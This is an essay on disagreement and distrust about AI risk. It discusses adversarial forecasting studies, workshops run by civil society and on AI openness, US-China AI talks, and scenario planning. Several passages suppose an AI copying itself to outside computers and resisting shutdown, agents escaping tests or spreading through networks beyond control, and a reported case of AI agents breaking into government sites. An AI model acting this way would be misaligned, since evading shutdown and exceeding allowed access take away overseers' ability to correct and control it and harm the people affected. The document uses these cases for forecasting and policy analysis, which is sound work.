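The best evidence on honest disagreement about AI risk comes from a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions, to forecast threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Some critics replied that the two groups had hardly engaged with each other, or that few of the specialists knew the case for AI risk well enough to make it.

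The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this second project, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*. The project used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds.

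Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

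The participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other camp. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when the forum became combative. The institute paid people for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

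| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to how policymakers and the public had reacted to OpenAI's newly released GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had told them. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typing error.

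Small changes in belief may be normal in adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had tried it. When asked whether they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, about 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a complicated answer. They rarely gave up their original theory but often gained a more nuanced view of the problem.

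### What the two camps came to understand

At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk rests on theory. The concerned participants said that progress is fast, that nobody knows how to make powerful AI reliably pursue human aims, and that companies have reasons to be careless. Each camp could explain the other's case much as the other camp did, so the disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding.

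They also agreed on more than is apparent from the headline numbers. Both camps gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people miserable within the next thousand years. But the sceptics' median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

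Several sceptics found their own estimates alarming. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity. Organisers can use this, because people who will never agree on a probability may still support the same precautions, as some players in Saltby could.

The organisers picked these 22 people partly for being collaborative, so the project shows what happens when people argue in good faith but offers little evidence about people who don't. The set-up would also have annoyed a suspicious sceptic. Open Philanthropy funded the project and recommended many of the concerned participants. Only the sceptics received preparatory reading on AI risk, and the question sessions with AI risk experts were mainly for them, which could imply that they were the ones who had missed something. Even so,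 seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the other group and only one was dissatisfied, though the developer in the coastal town would probably have left after seeing who funded the project.

### How a conditional forecast works

The search for cruxes depended on conditional forecasts, which are estimates of how likely one event is if another happens. The hospital's technology director, who trusts AI, might put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 1%. The facilitator then asks about an event everyone could observe: by the end of 2030, an independent evaluator reports that an AI system copied itself to outside computers and kept running after its operators tried to stop it.

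She gives this a 20% chance. If it happens, she will put the risk of catastrophe at 4%. If it doesn't, she will put it at 0.25%. Her estimates are consistent if the two possible futures, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, average out to what she believes today:

0.20 × 4% + 0.80 × 0.25% = 0.8% + 0.2% = 1%.

If she had said 4% and 1%, the total would have been 1.6%, and she would have had to change one of her answers. The same calculation limits how likely she can consider a large increase. Someone whose estimate is 1% can't give more than a 25% chance of later raising it to 4%, because 25% of 4% is already 1%. So a sceptic who expects only a small change may be doing the arithmetic correctly.

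Her colleague, who worries about uncontrolled AI agents, answers the same questions:

| | Technology director | Worried colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event by 2030 | 20% | 60% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it happens | 4% | 35% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.25% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 1% | 25% |

Nobody will know before 2100 which of them is right about catastrophe, but they have also given probabilities of 20% and 60% for an event whose outcome will be public by 2030. The colleague has promised to lower their estimate of catastrophe from 25% to 10% if the evaluator finds nothing, and the director has promised to quadruple hers if the event happens.

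Each also expects the other's estimate to change. If the director's probabilities are right, her colleague's estimate should fall to an average of 15% (0.20 × 35% + 0.80 × 10%). If the colleague's are right, the director's estimate should rise to an average of 2.5%. In the meantime, they can discuss a much better workshop subject than the fate of humanity, namely what AI systems are likely to do in the next few years.

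The event needs careful wording. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that a sceptic may imagine a harmless case that only technically meets the definition, while a worried person imagines an AI defying a government. People also treat events as signs of risk, not only as causes of it. Someone who says that risk would be higher in a world with strict AI laws may only mean that governments would pass such laws after something alarming happened.

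### The search for questions that would change minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of the most promising into questions that each person answered in about ten minutes, and allowed closer to an hour for each of four questions. The medians below come from different people, so the rows may not satisfy the formula exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk if yes / if no, concerned | Risk if yes / if no, sceptics |
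|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their view of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their view of the risk | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

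The question about replication and shutdown was one of the best for bringing the camps together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. This was less than they had hoped. People can learn only so much about the rest of the century from events before 2030, and the project may have missed better questions.

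The camps mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants would learn most from the state of alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the aims people intend. The sceptics wanted evidence of new lethal technologies or of AI actually seeking power. So a workshop that spends all day on the question one side finds decisive may leave the other side unmoved. Each camp would also learn a lot if people it respects changed their minds. This suggests that a formerly sceptical colleague who has become worried would persuade the technology director more than another alarmed expert would, though the forecasts don't test that directly.

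### What has happened since

Most of the questions will stay open until 2030, but some have already resolved. The 2022 tournament asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters said 2035 and the specialists said 2030. A Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so both forecasts were too late, and the superforecasters' was further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions on a wider range of subjects that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that the two groups did about equally well.

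The medal doesn't prove that the sceptics were wrong about the danger, though a worried participant might take it that way. Neither camp had treated mathematics as a strong sign of danger. In 2023, the sceptics thought it more likely than the concerned group did that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and they said that this would hardly change their estimates of the danger.

Recent misbehaviour by AI agents is more relevant. The Brazilian magazine *Veja*, in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, reports that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and several US government sites, and that similar reports about other laboratories followed. The sceptics had said that real demonstrations would change their views where theory had not. The reported break-ins don't settle the question about replication and shutdown, which needs a finding from an evaluator. But an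 organiser who invites sceptics now can't assume that they still hold their 2023 views.

### When people doubt each other's honesty

The technology director and her colleague disagree, but each believes the other is reporting a real opinion. A distrustful person takes the same statement as a tactic. If a company's scientist puts the risk at 1%, a critic may conclude that the company wants to avoid regulation, and if the scientist says 25%, that it wants to make its product sound powerful. No number would gain the critic's trust, and neither would a conditional forecast if the critic expects the company to influence the evaluator.

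An organiser can find out whether participants simply disagree or also distrust one another by asking each person beforehand, "Whose measurement would you accept if it went against you?" People who disagree in good faith can usually name someone. If participants can't, the group has to choose an evaluator before it chooses a question. The two sides could each nominate one evaluator and let those two pick a third, or they could agree on the test and publish its design before anyone runs it.

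Three pairs of groups show different kinds of distrust. Critics of AI companies mainly doubt what the companies tell them. Civil-society groups often object to the agenda set by people who focus on catastrophe. The United States and China each worry about how the other would use an advantage.

### AI companies and their critics

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel et al., 2026) collects many of the critics' complaints. A few large companies control the computing power that advanced AI needs, and they strongly influence which risks policymakers discuss. Some practise "open-washing", advertising a model as open while withholding parts that outsiders would need to check or rebuild it. People who have watched this happen will reasonably suspect that a company-sponsored scenario workshop is another example of it.

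Company staff have reasons for caution too. A frank remark about a weak safeguard could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and a researcher who speculates about next year's model may give away a trade secret. Competition law is another problem if several companies attend. It generally forbids rivals to coordinate on prices or output, and companies that discuss delaying releases could appear to be doing that, even if their motive is safety.

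Using a fictional company removes some of these difficulties. The organiser could invent its models, customers and prices, then ask, "If one of its agents broke out of a test on Friday night, who outside the company would know by Monday?" Staff from real companies can answer without describing their own procedures. Critics can say what evidence they would need before believing the fictional company's account, such as logs checked by an outside engineer. A lawyer can read the agenda beforehand and stop the discussion if it turns to real launch dates.

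The debrief is harder, because participants must then compare the invented company with the real ones. The organiser could ask each company beforehand to bring one written commitment that it is free to make, such as telling a named outside body about any such break-out within 72 hours. Critics who leave with nothing more than a good impression of the staff will think, perhaps rightly, that the company used them for publicity.

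### Civil-society groups and people focused on catastrophe

In November 2023, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that focused on the most advanced models. The day before it began, campaigners and researchers met in London at the AI and Society Forum. Freeguard's *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* describes a 45-minute workshop there, run by the group Connected by Data, in which people designed the summit they would have preferred.

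The organisers offered 12 challenges that a parliamentary committee had listed, from bias and privacy to existential risk, and added four of their own. The participants thought the list was too much about things and too little about people, so they added more challenges and then voted. They chose people power, equity, democracy, regulatory capture and economic growth. None of these came from the committee's list, so existential risk, bias and privacy were all left out.

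People then summed up their message to Bletchley in about five words each. One wrote "I don't feel represented there", another "Safety is the bare minimum" and a third "AI discussions dangerously polarised". The group on equity complained that a handful of men at the top were running things. This was a short session for people who had chosen to attend a critical event, so it can't show what civil society as a whole thinks. The participants cared about AI, and they objected mainly to who had chosen the subject and who was in the room, rather than to anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction.

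A better forecast therefore won't help much. If someone thinks that talk of extinction distracts from software that already treats people unfairly, asking her for the chance of extinction by 2100 is more of the talk she objects to. An organiser should let each side write half the scenarios and half the questions. In the hospital example, campaigners might write a scenario in which software sends poorer patients to the back of the queue without anyone being told, and the people worried about catastrophe might write one in which an agent spreads through the network and nobody can switch it off.

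The group can then ask which measures would help in both cases. An independent inspector with access to the software's records would, and so would a duty to report failures. Other measures will help in only one case. For example, a test for self-replication wouldn't help the patients in the queue. The group should say so openly, because money spent on one problem isn't available for the other.

### A workshop that did not seek consensus

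Smith, Patel and colleagues describe their attempt to keep such differences in view at a workshop on what responsible openness in AI would look like. That question divides even people who share a dislike of corporate power. A steering committee invited 88 people and found 12 more through nominations, and 75 of them registered. Just over half came from universities, 20% from civil society, 15% from industry and 9% from government. About a third received help with travel costs.

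The first day consisted of talks and panels. On the second day, participants worked in groups of seven to nine. The organisers had mixed sectors and backgrounds within each group beforehand, and kept the groups together for three sessions. In the first session, participants imagined the world they wanted in ten years. In the second, they turned that vision into actions, and in the third, they listed what researchers still needed to find out. They wrote on sticky notes, sorted them into clusters and discussed the results.

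The organisers chose not to seek consensus because, in their view, it tends to suppress minority views and conflicting interests. They also say they had originally expected the groups to converge, so the plan may have been less settled than it sounds. The groups largely agreed on the future they wanted, one with shared prosperity, democratic control and a healthy environment, but diverged once they had to propose actions. One group's list contained both "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and "Closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities". Elsewhere, some people wanted legal protection for developers who release open models, while others wanted those developers to be liable for foreseeable harm.

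The researchers sorted these clashes into four tensions:

- whether openness is a goal in itself or a means to other goals
- whether to release more models or help more people use them
- whether openness should be compulsory or conditional
- whether openness is enough on its own or depends on how people build, govern and use the systems

Publishing contradictory proposals side by side is a good way to reassure distrustful participants, who can see that nobody has edited them out. But it also lets two people put opposite notes on the same sheet without having to explain themselves. The researchers found most of the tensions afterwards, by comparing proposals that could not easily coexist, rather than through argument among participants. A further session could have taken one such pair and asked, "If somebody used an open model to do foreseeable harm, who should pay?"

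It is also unclear how much distrust there was to overcome. Industry had about 11 places, and the invitations went mainly to people with experience of open software or of AI's social effects. Nobody measured trust before or after the workshop. The lead analyst had helped run it, and the co-authors who discussed the findings with her had taken part. The workshop shows that a mixed group can produce an agenda without agreeing on everything, but not that AI companies and their fiercest critics could do the same.

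### The United States and China

In late September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House had promised a meeting by November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because President Trump dislikes the term AI. Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both announcements.

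The difference may matter. Many researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far beyond human ability, so two officials could disagree in good faith about whether a faulty trading program counts as an incident. Anyone who runs an exercise for the two sides should define incidents with examples rather than labels such as "superintelligence".

The exchanges that followed were friendly but had little substance. On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions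 that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both Bessent's account and a more general one from the Chinese state news agency, which reported Xi as saying that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

The distrust is easy to see. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that Washington had tightened its limits on China's access to AI technology days earlier and that Beijing was threatening to retaliate. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. *Veja* reported that the two sides still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

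Unofficial talks between experts, often called Track II diplomacy, can explore subjects that officials avoid. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began one such dialogue on AI and national security in 2019, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023. The scientists' meetings have produced joint statements, which record what everyone could agree to sign but don't explore what could happen. Unofficial groups tend to publish little about their discussions, so outsiders can rarely tell whether the participants worked through scenarios or whether doing so helped. This is a pity, because players in a game like RAND's can only guess how Beijing would react, and Chinese participants could correct those guesses.

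The unfinished incident channel would make a good subject. Imagine that an AI agent shuts down a port in California, and that the American team thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Chinese officials call to say that the agent escaped from a test. The Americans believe that Beijing would make this call in 90% of accidents, and also in 60% of attacks, since an attacker has every reason to lie. The chance of an accident then rises only from 50% to 60%:

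(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 60%.

Suppose the caller also sends records of what the agent did. The Americans think an honest caller could supply convincing records 80% of the time and a liar could forge them 10% of the time. The chance of an accident rises to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.03), or about 92%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a channel that carries only assurances is of limited use between countries that distrust each other.

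In the exercise, each team would list the evidence it would want to receive after an incident, then the evidence it would be willing to send. The lists won't match, and officials could use the gaps to decide what the channel should carry. The teams don't have to trust each other to take part. This modest start also fits a suggestion by George Chen, a consultant, who told *The Straits Times* that both sides might pick something relatively easy to show results and build trust. He was talking about farm trade, which he thought much simpler than AI or chips.

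### Would transformative scenario planning work here?

Enmity alone would not rule out Kahane's method, since guerrillas and landowners took part in Colombia. The three pairings differ more in whether they share the dislike of the present course that the method depends on:

| Parties | Is the present course unacceptable to both? | What makes frank talk difficult | Who might convene |
|---|---|---|---|
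| AI companies and critics | To the critics, but much less to companies that profit from it | Trade secrets, employment contracts, competition law | A university or professional body that takes money from neither |
| Civil-society groups and people focused on catastrophe | Probably, for different reasons | Dependence on funders, and criticism from their own supporters | A parliamentary committee or national academy |
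| The United States and China | Only as regards accidents and loss of control | State secrets, export controls, suspicion at home | A research institute from each country, meeting in a third |

Civil-society groups and people worried about catastrophe look like the best candidates. Both tend to think that a few companies have too much power over the technology, and neither has managed to change this alone. They can also speak fairly freely. Their main difficulty is funding, because if a well-known funder of work on catastrophic risk paid for the exercise, that would confirm what people at the London forum already suspected. The parliamentary committee whose list the forum used had at least included both bias and existential risk, which most potential hosts have not done.

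The companies are a harder case. A company that is winning has no obvious reason to want a different course, though it might if it fears a disaster or a rival with lower standards. Kahane's participants usually spoke as individuals, but a company may not let its employees do that on a subject that affects its share price. Former employees could speak more freely, if their contracts allow it. They cannot commit the company to anything, so inviting them would suit an exercise that explores what could happen rather than one that needs the company to act.

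Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems to find the competition itself unacceptable, and each would probably rather accept its risks than lose. An exercise on ending the race would therefore lack the shared discomfort that Kahane relies on, but one on accidents could have it, because an AI agent that escapes control is no use to either side. Participants would have to leave out classified material, and also technical details, because telling a foreigner how a controlled technology works can count as an export. The resulting scenario would be far too vague for flood planning, but detailed enough for deciding who should call whom, and with what evidence.

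Two hosts, one from each country, would give both teams someone to take complaints to. Meeting in a third country would spare them from meeting on a rival's territory, as Austria did for the Cypriots. The hosts should also agree beforehand on who will brief the officials in charge of the incident channel. Otherwise the teams could work out what each side needs to hear, but those officials would never learn it.
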